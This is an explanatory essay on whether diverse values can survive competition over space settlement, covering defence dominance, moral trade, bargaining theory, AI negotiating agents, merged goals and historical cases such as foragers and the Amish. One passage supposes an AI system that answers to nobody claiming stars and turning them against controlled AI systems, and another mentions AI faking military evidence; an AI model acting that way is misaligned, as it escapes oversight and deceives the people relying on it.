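Reaching a star first is worth much less if someone can take it away. One argument that defenders would have the advantage in space is that attackers have to send everything they need across light years, while defenders have a whole star system to work with. Sandberg adds that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader got them. The invader would then have used up resources on the trip and gained nothing. That deters anyone who wants the resources, but it might not deter someone who wants the defenders gone.

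In the standard model of cosmology, clusters of galaxies that gravity does not hold together lose all contact in about 100 billion years because the universe is expanding. The philosopher Toby Ord made the same point about groups of galaxies in a 2021 paper on the limits of the reachable universe. Once contact is lost, rivals in separate clusters could not attack one another, however strong they became. Rivals within the same cluster could still reach one another, and their protection would depend on weapons and distance.

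A commenter under Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space is defence-dominant at perhaps 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving locust-like values unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The 80 per cent is a personal guess. Treating the remaining 20 per cent as the expected loss assumes that unchecked competition would destroy no value if space is defence-dominant and all of it otherwise.

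The first half of that assumption is doubtful. If locusts reach the stars first, they have the advantage. Defence dominance ends the fighting over settled stars, but it also makes it matter more who settles them first.

Other replies in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* questioned the 80 per cent figure. The most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly. An attacker might also be able to set off a chain reaction, such as making stars explode. The worst case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The same commenter thought it about 40 per cent likely that agents in our universe could cause this, but didn't count it against defence dominance because it wins nobody any resources. That makes sense as a definition, but it means that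 defence dominance wouldn't guarantee the survival of people living in a star system. Carlsmith has said he is struck by how confident people are that space warfare favours defenders.

### Shares that last and people who have none

If defence does beat attack, Forethought infers that the first division of star systems could last indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. The music lovers could then start their concerts without losing their share of the stars, since extra growth would not get anyone more.

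How space is divided would matter a great deal. Forethought warns that finders keepers would favour whoever is most powerful when settlement starts, that an auction would favour whoever is richest, and that a formal allocation procedure may rest on a mistaken principle.

If the four communities in year 10 each bid everything they had in an auction for the stars, the savers would get 29 per cent and the others about 24 per cent each. An equal split would give each community 25 per cent. Under finders keepers, each of the three spending communities could get anything from nothing to a third, depending on whether they worked together.

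Even a community with a thousandth of the galaxies reachable at 80 per cent of light speed would own about 760,000 of them. People who want to live by their own values therefore have a strong reason not to worry much about the size of their share, as long as they have one.

Those without a share at the start would depend on gifts or on trading something the owners wanted. They could include poor countries, people not yet born and any AI systems that can't own property. Defence dominance would also make it hard for outsiders to stop owners from doing things they objected to. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that if a distant settlement created terrible suffering, nobody could fight a just war to stop it. Pluralism between star systems could therefore be permanent even if some of those systems were permanent tyrannies.

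### Competitors from elsewhere

Even if everyone on Earth agreed to expand slowly, they might lose out to aliens. In the "grabby aliens" model, which Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021, some civilisations expand fast and prevent others from arising in the space they fill. This would help to explain why humans have appeared so early in the universe's history, because much later the space would already be taken.

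In such a universe, expanders own nearly everything even if they are very rare. Suppose one civilisation in a million settles a thousand galaxies, each with 100 billion stars, and the rest keep one star each. The expander would hold all but about one in 100 million of the occupied stars. This selects strongly for willingness to expand. We can infer little from it about what expanders do afterwards, because a civilisation that wants music everywhere would expand too.

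Carlsmith thinks a civilisation that restrained its own competition would lose to aliens that were fully developed power maximisers, or get caught in wasteful arms races with them. But he doubts there are any within reach, because he thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no sign of aliens is that life is very rare and the universe is very big. He finds the reasoning behind the grabby aliens model "very fancy" by comparison. Forethought guesses that there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our region if all life on Earth died out. Nobody has observations that could show whether there are aliens within reach.

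Aliens would be outside competitors, which Bostrom's singleton is supposed not to have. If territory is easier to defend than to attack, the aliens could take only what the singleton hasn't reached when they arrive.

### Law and proposals for settlement

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate the Moon, planets or any other part of outer space, by claiming sovereignty or by occupying it. It also makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to supervise them. As written, the treaty rules out Hanson's first-come rule, at least for states.

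The Outer Space Treaty does not say how to divide resources. Governments disagree about whether a company may own what it mines in space, and a 2015 US law allows US citizens to. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for an international system to manage the Moon's resources, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. No court or police force can make a powerful state comply with the Outer Space Treaty, and any party can leave with a year's notice. The treaty was written for governments on Earth, and it has no rules for self-copying machines that arrive at another star thousands of years after the state that launched them has disappeared.

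Recent proposals are mostly sketches. Forethought's 2025 options for allocating space are more possibilities to be wary of than recommendations. Forethought thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, which would leave little time to agree on rules. Carlsmith lists enforced limits on settlement as one way to restrain competition.

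The commenter who worried about distant tyrannies wants competent government in place before anyone launches, because a launch may be irreversible. The commenter is optimistic about achieving this, because people have practiced governing for only a few thousand years, and with poor technology. The comment builds on a piece by Jordan Stone about how interstellar travel could doom the long-term future.

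A delay would be hard to enforce. Sandberg's analysis suggests that groups with good prospects should want to wait until their technology matures, but waiting suits the richest group best, so a poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret. One launch might be enough, because the probe copies itself. A 5-kilogram probe at 99 per cent of light speed has about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules of kinetic energy, or 2 to 3 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year. Building the launcher in secret would be much harder than finding the energy, at least at first.

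If only some groups delayed settling space, that could also decide the race. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, which its author calls a quick draft, considers a world with several superintelligent AI systems. Those that answer to police forces, armies or governments might never settle space, because their controllers oppose it or it lies outside their mandate. An AI system that answered to nobody would have no such limits, and could claim stars and use them against the systems that had not settled space.

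## Trades and merged goals between agents with different values

In a race for the stars, any galaxy the savers reach first is lost to everyone else. But the four communities want different things. The lovers of wild land may care most about Earth's forests, the worshippers about a few holy places, and the savers only about the size of their fortune. The savers could promise never to touch the forests in return for a thousand distant galaxies, and both sides might prefer that to racing. A bargain can leave even a slow-growing group, which would lose a race, with what it values most, as long as the others lose little by giving it up.

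### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, since he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they care about much more, so both think the trade makes the world better.

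Even opponents can trade. Ord imagines a supporter and an opponent of gun control who each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they instead give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. This can work even if each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then value the two campaign donations together at only $500 to their own side, so they should agree if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

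Such trades are rare. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader in different states swap votes, and a federal appeals court later ruled this legal. Before the 2012 election, a website offered to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before arranging any trades.

Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating steak and that he wasn't about to give up meat anyway. The second is harder to check, because even Paul may not know. A deposit that he forfeits if he cheats can deal with the first problem, but no contract can show what he would have done without the deal.

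A moral trade only has to be good according to the values of the people who make it. The savers and the music lovers might agree to divide the wild land between them, which would leave the people who love that land worse off. Ord thinks such harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part.

### Sharing the same resources

Some groups can do better by using the same resources together than by dividing them up. Suppose two groups each control half of all resources, and each values resources in proportion to how much goes to its ideal use. If each goes its own way, each scores 0.5, half of what it would score if it owned everything. If they instead put all the resources to a use that each rates at 90 per cent of its own ideal, each scores 0.9. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of people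 who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom, who might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

This can help a small group even more. If one group has 95 per cent of resources and the other 5 per cent, the larger group won't put everything into the shared use, since its score would fall from 0.95 to 0.9. But suppose half of all resources go to the shared use and the larger group spends the other half on its own ideal. The larger group still scores 0.95, and the smaller group's score rises from 0.05 to 0.45. The larger group would probably want some of the gain. Under John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, the smaller group ends up with 0.25 and the larger with about 0.97.

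These gains depend on the 90 per cent rating. If each group rated the best shared use at only 50 per cent, two equal groups would gain nothing from it. The scores also measure how well the world satisfies each group's values, not how varied it is. Two groups that adopt the shared use may both be satisfied yet live in exactly the same way, which would disappoint anyone who wants variety for its own sake or as insurance against mistakes.

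### When trade could secure most of what is possible

Forethought considers whether trade could make the future nearly as good as possible, even if only a minority of people are trying to make it so. It is most optimistic about trade when some groups are easy to satisfy. Suppose most people would consider a flourishing Milky Way almost as good as a flourishing universe, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible everywhere. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The four communities could make a similar deal if three of them mainly care about things on Earth.

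Groups can also trade because they care about different times or have different attitudes to risk. Those who want to help people alive today could give up distant resources for immediate ones. Groups that are more willing to take risks could accept galaxies that aliens may already have settled.

Trade helps much less if several groups always want more resources and have very specific ideas about how to use them. Forethought gives the example of two people who agree that worship matters but worship different gods. Neither gains anything from a temple to the other's god, so each would do better to trade with an environmentalist than with the other. The worshippers in the four-community case might therefore gain more from trading with the music lovers than with a rival church.

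Wealth could make this problem more common. Once people can satisfy their ordinary wants with a tiny fraction of their income, they may spend the rest on whatever they never get enough of, such as saving lives or building shrines to themselves. Forethought points out that people might accept a modest deal today but drive a much harder bargain once they were very rich. The advantage therefore lies in trading before groups grow rich.

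The results of trade also depend on who takes part. If only a few people hold power, they may hold only a few of the values that people have today, and nobody will bargain for the rest. Majority rule has a similar weakness, since a majority can ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority. Trade may also come too late if competition or an early lock-in has already settled the outcome.

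Some goods benefit everyone who values them, whoever pays for them. Suppose each of 100 people gets 1 point for every dollar they spend on their own project and 0.1 points for every dollar anyone spends on preserving Earth's forests. Acting alone, each spends nothing on the forests. If they all agree to spend a dollar on them, each gets 10 points instead of 1. This outcome is the reverse of Bostrom's free-rider problem, in which nobody pays to protect eudaemonic life. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* finds that coordination and widely spread power increase spending on shared goods under most of the preferences it models. But some people may spend a fixed fraction of their income on each kind of good whatever it costs, and an agreement would not change how much they spend.

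### Threats

Willingness to pay for something also gives others a reason to threaten it. Ord notes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this could reduce the value of moral trade but not make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if offers made things worse.

Threats are harder to escape. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over his resources, Bob can't avoid the harm just by refusing to trade. Forethought argues that he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

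The damage from executed threats depends on how bad the threatened outcomes are. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats and the rest for good purposes. If a unit of harm cancels a unit of good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98 per cent of what it could have been. If a unit of harm cancels 100 units of good, the future is worth 0.99 − 1, which is slightly worse than nothing. This is why Forethought thinks executed threats could make a future of trade worse than extinction on some moral views.

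Groups that give in to threats but never make them can lose most of what they own, even if no threat is carried out. Nobody would have a reason to threaten a group that was certain never to give in. But to convince others that it won't give in, a group might have to let some threats be carried out. Forethought would make significant sacrifices to prevent threats, but is unsure whether different groups could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented them.

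### Does abundance make agreement easier?

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2024) argues that the prospect of enormous wealth should make people less willing to fight over how to divide it. The title comes from Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. He compares a world where total resources stay fixed with one where they grow a thousandfold. Someone who expects to become hundreds of times richer should care much less about whether they get 50 or 90 per cent of the total.

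Large growth in resources could make a fair split more attractive than a fight. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. Total resources then grow, and each group can either accept half or try to seize 90 per cent and risk ending up with only what it started with. If resources grow by 50 per cent, trying to seize 90 per cent is the better choice unless the chance of failure exceeds 59 per cent. If they grow a thousandfold, a fair split is better once the chance of failure reaches 8 per cent. War could also destroy what the groups already have, which would make a fair split even more attractive.

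This argument works only for people who value extra resources less as they get richer. A group that values each extra galaxy as much as the last, as the savers do, would accept up to a 44 per cent chance of failure to seize the larger share, however great the expansion.

Drexler sees goods whose value depends on rank as a limit to his argument. Two groups can't both be the richest, and he thinks the desire for power over others is a more serious problem. His argument also requires people to see the abundance coming, since they have to decide how to divide it before it arrives. He claims that one side's wealth need not threaten another's security, but puts off explaining why. Much of the argument depends on that claim, because a group that fears an attack will want a larger share even if it has no other use for one.

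### Why rational agents still fight

If everyone prefers a deal to a fight, it is puzzling that fights happen. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) shows why this is hard to explain. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each side on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. In general, if one side wins with probability p, both sides do better than fighting when that side's share is between p minus its own cost of war and p plus the other side's cost, with shares and costs measured as fractions of the total.

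Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational states might still miss such a deal. One is that each knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms. Lack of information alone would not cause a war, since the states could tell each other the facts, but the incentive to exaggerate means that neither can believe what the other says.

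The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. This applies to the savers, because they grow stronger every year. Suppose the $100 stands for a piece of land, and the savers' chance of winning a war will rise from 50 per cent today to 90 per cent in 20 years. By then they would accept no less than $70, which leaves the music lovers with $30 at most and possibly nothing. The savers could promise now to leave them $40 later, which both sides would prefer to a war today. But nothing will make the savers keep the promise, so the music lovers may attack while they still have an even chance of winning.

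Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes, such as a throne, are a common cause of war, because states can usually pay each other or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems too.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligent AI. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk that a state falling behind will attack before its rival succeeds.

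### How AI could help or hurt

AI might reduce both problems. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, and to make negotiating so much easier that agents could search for deals nobody would think of today. Two rival communities might also let an AI system they both trust inspect their armies and report only the odds of victory, so neither has to reveal to the other where its weapons are. Some researchers go further and propose treaties that jointly built AI would enforce.

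But AI doesn't remove the incentive to lie. A community that gains by looking stronger than it is could use its AI systems to fake evidence of an army, and inspectors would have to detect the fakes. If two AI systems show each other their code, each still has to check that the code it sees is the code actually running. Whether AI makes bargains easier therefore depends on whether verification improves faster than forgery, which nobody knows yet.

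Ord points out that most forms of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, would tell a person to break a moral trade if they could do so without punishment or harm to their reputation. Someone who strictly refuses to break promises is a better trading partner. A community might therefore benefit from building AI systems that keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it, and from letting other communities check that they do.

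### AI agents that negotiate for people

Researchers have begun to test how well today's language models negotiate. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), pairs of AI agents bargained over supply contracts, with one side knowing something the other didn't. They reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of cases and secured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains, before counting the cost of delay. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers. After the cost of delay, the agents kept 66 per cent of the possible gains, against 96 per cent for the ideal bargainers.

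More capable models got more of the gains and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than no deal. That could matter for pluralism because communities with weaker agents would be more likely to accept bad terms. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of negotiations between AI agents in consumer markets, noted that few researchers had examined how an agent's abilities affect what consumers get when dealing with a business's agent.

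Knowing what the other side wants does not seem to be enough for agents to trade well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents their partner's preferences in bargains over several issues at once. The agents understood these preferences accurately and early, but often made concessions without asking for anything they valued in return. The opening offers largely determined the final deals. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the deals more efficient.

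This is a bad sign for moral trade, in which each side gains by giving up what matters less to it for what matters more. The models may improve, but the experiment shows that a bargainer can understand someone else's values and still miss the trade.

AI agents also don't bargain as people do. In one exchange from *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), a buyer run by a small OpenAI model offered $350, and the seller, run by a Google model, rejected it and asked for $375. The buyer then offered less than $350, and they still reached a deal. A human seller might well have walked away. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people seem to follow unwritten rules of fairness, while agents designed to maximise gains met frequent rejections, which could be a disadvantage in lasting relationships. It recommends checking both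 how much an agent wins and whether its strategy matches the intentions and risk tolerance of the person it represents.

This check may be the most important one for a community that bargains over its way of life, because an agent that gets the music lovers an excellent price for their concert halls has failed them if they never wanted to sell.

### Merging values

Instead of bargaining repeatedly, groups could replace their separate agents with one that pursues a combination of their goals. The usual proposal is to give each group's goal a weight and have the merged agent maximise the weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi supplied a mathematical justification for this. An arrangement is efficient if no change could help one party without hurting another. If the parties have the same beliefs, every efficient arrangement maximises a weighted sum of their goals for some choice of fixed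 weights.

Merging ends the waste of fighting and racing. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, has pointed out that it also brings economies of scale. Large organisations lose some of the advantages of size because their members want different things, which leads to supervision, rules and internal politics. Copies of an agent that all pursue the same goal avoid most of these problems. If so, groups that merge will outgrow groups that don't. A community that stays out and grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly than a merged rival of the same size would fall to 1 per cent of their combined wealth in about 460 years. A community might then have to merge to keep up, even if it would rather stay independent.

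A small change in the weights can decide whether a group gets most of what it wants or nothing. The two groups in the example each rate a shared use of resources at 90 per cent of their own ideal. If the smaller group's goal has a weight of 11 per cent, the merged agent puts everything into the shared use, and the smaller group gets 90 per cent of its ideal. If the weight is 9 per cent, it puts everything into the larger group's ideal, and the smaller group gets nothing.

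The merged agent behaves abruptly because both groups value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. If they valued every doubling of their resources equally, and no use of the resources served both groups, the merged agent would give each group a share equal to its weight. A group with open-ended goals therefore shouldn't assume that a 5 per cent weight in a merger will get it 5 per cent of the resources. It could ask for a guaranteed minimum instead.

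### Rewarding whoever predicted better

Harsanyi's result assumes the parties agree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what changes when they disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them before either has seen it. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it is green.

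If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the cake's color.

A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum could not carry out the bet. With equal weights, it would cut a red cake in half, because two halves have a total value of 40 and giving Alice everything has a value of 30. To be efficient, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot then observes. After it sees a red cake, the weights are 90 to 10 in Alice's favour, so it gives her the whole cake.

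Over a long period, this brings back a kind of selection. Suppose two groups merge with equal weights in the world from the market models, where 60 per cent of years are wet. One group believes this, and the other thinks wet and dry years are equally likely. The second group's weight falls to 1 per cent after about 228 years, the same time it took a trader with those beliefs to lose out in the market. Saving more no longer increases a group's weight, but forecasting more accurately still does.

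A group can lose almost all its weight in a merged goal if it makes one confident prediction that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the four communities merge their goals with equal weights, and the worshippers are 99 per cent sure that the world will end within a century, while the others are certain that it won't. If it doesn't, the worshippers' weight drops from 25 per cent to about a third of 1 per cent.

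Critch and Russell assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If AI advisers help people agree on the facts, the weights may hardly change. But religious communities may not want to give up their predictions, and they could ask for fixed weights. Everyone would then expect to gain less from merging, just as Alice and Bob each expect 20 instead of 27 when they split the cake. A community that cares more about surviving than about winning its bets might accept the smaller gain.

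### Does merging end pluralism?

Merging could protect pluralism if the merged agent gave each community its own territory and let people live there as they chose. The savers could no longer overtake the others, because the agent would divide resources by the weights in its merged goal rather than by past growth. Values that would have disappeared under competition could then last indefinitely.

But if everyone merged, the result would be a singleton, with no outside power to correct its mistakes. Communities would also lose the ability to change their minds, unless the agent pursued their current wishes rather than those they had when they merged. And if one use of resources gave each group 90 per cent of what it wanted, the agent might replace their separate ways of life with a single one, and they would no longer be free to live differently. Whether merging preserves pluralism therefore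 depends on the goals the parties give the agent, especially whether those goals include the freedom to live separately and to leave.

The option to leave makes efficient agreements harder to reach, though. If the cake is red, Bob will wish he had not agreed to the bet, and if he can then walk away, Alice has no reason to make it. Critch and Russell note that their arrangement works only if the parties still uphold it after they learn who won. They hope that AI systems that several owners can share will make nations less likely to race against one another, but sharing requires the owners to give up some control over what happens next.

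### What bargaining can't protect

A group gets something from a bargain only if others need something from it or want to avoid a fight with it. In Fearon's example, a state with an even chance of winning a war can insist on $30 of the $100 at stake. A state whose chance is 20 per cent or less cannot insist on anything, because war costs it at least as much as it expects to win. If a community's share of wealth falls to 1 per cent while it waits to negotiate, others may no longer have a reason to bargain with it.

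Animals, people not yet born and AI systems without property have nothing to trade. They can still benefit if someone with resources cares about them, as animals do when Victoria pays Paul to stop eating them. Forethought expects that even a small minority could greatly improve the lives of digital beings if most people were indifferent and the improvements were cheap. But this protection ends if people like Victoria disappear or run out of money.

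An agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow as fast as possible, still has a reason to trade. It would give something up for more fuel now if the loss slowed it down less than the fuel sped it up. The music lovers might give it most of their wealth to speed up its launch, on condition that it leaves their solar system alone. They can't buy a slower race, and they have to trust it not to come back for the solar system later.

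Someone has to enforce whatever the parties agree. Ord suggests that each side could put money into escrow and lose it if it cheats. This works when the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating and a third party can safely hold it. In the four-community case, the savers could make the deposit in year 10, when the other three communities together own 71 per cent of all wealth. By year 296, the savers own 99 per cent, and the third party would have to be able to refuse if they asked for the deposit back.

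## What history and demography show

Foragers who lost their land to farmers had little to bargain with, and no third party could have held the farmers to a deal. Foraging is the clearest case of a way of life that competition removed almost everywhere. Other ways of life have lasted for centuries beside stronger or faster-growing neighbours, for reasons that may or may not still apply after advanced AI.

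### How farming replaced foraging

Farming feeds more people per hectare than hunting and gathering, even when each person eats worse. As populations grew and fought over land, farmers usually outnumbered foragers. Assadi argues that foragers had to move, die or take up farming. He thinks nobody chose this result, because Stone Age people could not coordinate across a continent.

The farmers' advantage could have been small. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* dates the earliest crops in the region, at Mehrgarh in what is now Pakistan, to about 8,500 years ago. By about 4,000 years ago, people in the fertile north lived mainly by producing food. If farmers rose from 1 to 99 per cent of the northern population over those 4,500 years, they needed to outgrow foragers by only about 0.2 per cent a year. Settled life shortens the gap between births, which could account for this difference.

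Farming populations grew faster, but their health often declined. In the 1980s, researchers found that adults in many regions became shorter after the change to farming, and that their bones showed more signs of disease. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, later studies largely support this, though height held steady or rose for a while in a few places. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, ran a greater risk of famine and caught more infections in their permanent settlements. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth among the early farmers, followed by a gradual recovery over some 6,000 years.

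Height is an unreliable sign of health here because the farmers differed partly in ancestry from the foragers. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimates height from ancient DNA and finds that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall, so some of the farmers would have been shorter even on the same diet. Bones are an imperfect guide too, since an illness marks the bones only of people who survive it for a while. But ancestry does not easily explain the bone disease, or the enamel defects caused by interrupted growth in early Indian farmers. The evidence that farming made people less healthy is fairly strong, but it does not prove that foragers would have refused to farm. Some may have wanted more children or a store of grain for the winter.

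Foragers could disappear by dying out or by becoming farmers. In Europe, ancient DNA points mainly to farmers moving in. *Ancient genomics*, a 2015 review, describes a farmer who lived in Sweden about 5,000 years ago and was more closely related to today's southern Europeans than to three foragers who lived there at about the same time. Farmers and foragers also had children together, which probably explains why genetically predicted height rose again in the following centuries.

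In central Anatolia, by contrast, Feldman and colleagues (2019) found that the first farmers descended mostly from local foragers. Those foragers adopted the more competitive method, which is the response described in Christiano's strategy-stealing argument. Their descendants survived but gave up foraging. Copying a rival's methods can't preserve a way of life that consists of not using them.

### What protected the Andaman Islanders

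The Andaman Islanders were safe from farmers because the Indian Ocean kept them apart, not because they had first competed well, as the strategy of growing now and spending later would require. They lost that safety when Britain founded a penal colony on the islands in 1858. Disease and violence reduced the Great Andamanese from several thousand people to a few dozen today. The Sentinelese, who live on a small island to the west, still hunt, fish and gather, and they attack strangers who land. Their arrows would not stop a modern state, so they now depend on India's choice to leave them alone and forbid anyone to approach the island.

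### How languages disappear

Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists just over 7,100 that people still use. It classes more than two-fifths of them as endangered, generally because fewer parents pass them on to their children.

Governments caused some language loss by force. Boarding schools in the United States, Canada and Australia took Indigenous children from their families and punished them for speaking their own languages. Australia had more than 250 Indigenous languages when the British arrived, and only about a dozen are still strong.

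Elsewhere, parents chose to change the language their children spoke. Most Irish families who switched to English in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did so to help their children trade, find work or emigrate. But English was the language of courts and commerce because England had conquered Ireland, so it is hard to say how voluntary the change was. Bromham and colleagues (2022) compared about 6,500 languages and found that contact with neighbouring languages did not by itself put a language at risk. Languages were in more danger where roads were denser and where people spent more years at school.

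Languages are also subject to a kind of frequency dependence that destroys variety, because a language becomes less useful as fewer people speak it. In a model by Abrams and Strogatz (2003), a language attracts new speakers at a rate proportional to its status multiplied by the 1.31 power of its share of speakers. If one language has one and a half times the status of another, it eventually replaces the other once it has more than about 21 per cent of the speakers. Real minority languages can fare better than the model predicts, partly because people can be bilingual and governments can raise a language's status, as Quebec did for French.

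A community can lose its language and keep its values. The Irish mostly gave up their language but remained Catholic. The number of languages lost is therefore a poor estimate of the number of ways of life lost, though a community that loses its language may find it harder to keep its children from joining the majority.

### Practices that look too costly to last

Assadi argues that costly practices survive because technology changes before selection can eliminate them. This fits his example of strict limits on nuclear power. Farmers had thousands of years to replace foragers at roughly one level of technology, whereas commercial nuclear power is about 70 years old. If cheaper electricity raised a country's growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, its economy would be less than 4 per cent larger after 70 years than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small to make anyone conquer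 or abandon a country.

A lasting practice may also be less of a disadvantage than it seems. A constitution that limits a ruler's power can make lenders and citizens trust the state more, and a demanding religion can keep out people who would take its help and give nothing back. The survival of such practices is weak evidence that competition tolerates waste, because nobody has measured the harms and benefits of most of them.

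### Hutterites and the limits of high birth rates

In 2004, Bostrom pointed to the Hutterites as an early sign that religions opposed to birth control might spread. The Hutterites are a Christian group, now almost entirely in North America, that lives in colonies and owns property in common. He put their average at nine children per woman, citing a 1953 study.

The figure was out of date by the time he used it. Sato (1994), in *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population*, used a church book to trace one branch of the group. Family size began to fall drastically among women born in 1931–35, mainly because married women had fewer children after 30. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports that the overall Hutterite rate had fallen from more than ten births per woman to 4.8 by 1990. Couples were marrying later, and more people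 were leaving. Steven Nolt, who directs the centre that carried out the census, also suggests that housing limits family size, since a couple in a colony can't simply add a room.

The Hutterites had 544 colonies in 2024, up from 483 in 2009, or about 0.8 per cent growth a year. Nearly three-quarters of Hutterites live in Canada, where the total population grew by more than a fifth over the same period, mostly through immigration. If colonies have stayed about the same size, the Hutterites' share of Canada's population has fallen, although they were once the standard example of a group that would outbreed its neighbours.

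### The Amish and the people who leave

The Amish, a related group known for restricting modern technology, have kept growing fast. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their North American population at 421,200, up from about 318,390 in 2017, which is growth of roughly 3 per cent a year. If that growth continued and the number of other Americans stayed at about 340 million, the Amish would outnumber them in about 215 years.

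The Amish population grows almost entirely through births. *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) estimates just over six children per woman, using both a national survey and printed Amish directories. At least 85 per cent of children join the church as adults, and few outsiders do. With three daughters per woman and 85 per cent of them staying, each generation is about two and a half times as large as the last. At this birth rate, the Amish would stop growing only if two-thirds of their children left.

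Most religious groups can lose a much smaller share of their children before they shrink. *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that a group with no converts shrinks if its women average fewer than one daughter who stays in the group. A group averaging 2.4 children per woman, or 1.2 daughters, therefore shrinks if more than about 17 per cent of those daughters leave.

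In one example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. A fifth of the first group's children switch to small families, and a quarter of the second group's children switch to large ones. The two types settle at about 75 and 25 per cent of a slowly shrinking population. Neither type disappears, despite the large gap in births, because people keep switching in both directions.

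Religious Americans have more children than others, but in the United States as a whole, departures from religion have outweighed that advantage. The share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019, and religious Americans' birth rates fell roughly in parallel with everyone else's. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* checks Eric Kaufmann's 2010 book, which forecast that high birth rates would make societies more religious. Mormon membership grew by less than 20 per cent between 2010 and 2020, although the book cited 30 per cent a decade as a conservative projection. Secular districts of France began having smaller families in the eighteenth century, but the country still became secular. The clearest exceptions to this pattern were the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) and groups such as the Amish.

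A commenter on the retrospective thought the exceptions might matter more in the long run. The share of young Amish who leave has fallen from between 18 and 24 per cent to between 10 and 15 per cent. If those who leave are the least suited to Amish life, each generation that remains may be more committed than the last. Another commenter replied that the share might have fallen because the outside world became less attractive. It could rise again if farmland became too expensive, or if the state ended the exemption that lets Amish children leave school early.

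Amish children mostly inherit membership in a community, rather than a family tendency to have many children. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that among Amish couples who married between 1820 and 1879, the correlation between their family size and their parents' was below 0.1. Having a large family was a rule of the community, so anyone who left could stop following it at once. Stone and colleagues find hints that some less strict Amish groups have begun to limit births, but no sign of this among the strictest.

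High fertility also protects small communities. If Amish women had the American average of about 1.66 children, the group would shrink by nearly 30 per cent each generation at the same rate of departure. The Shakers, another American sect, forbade sex and relied on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have a handful now.

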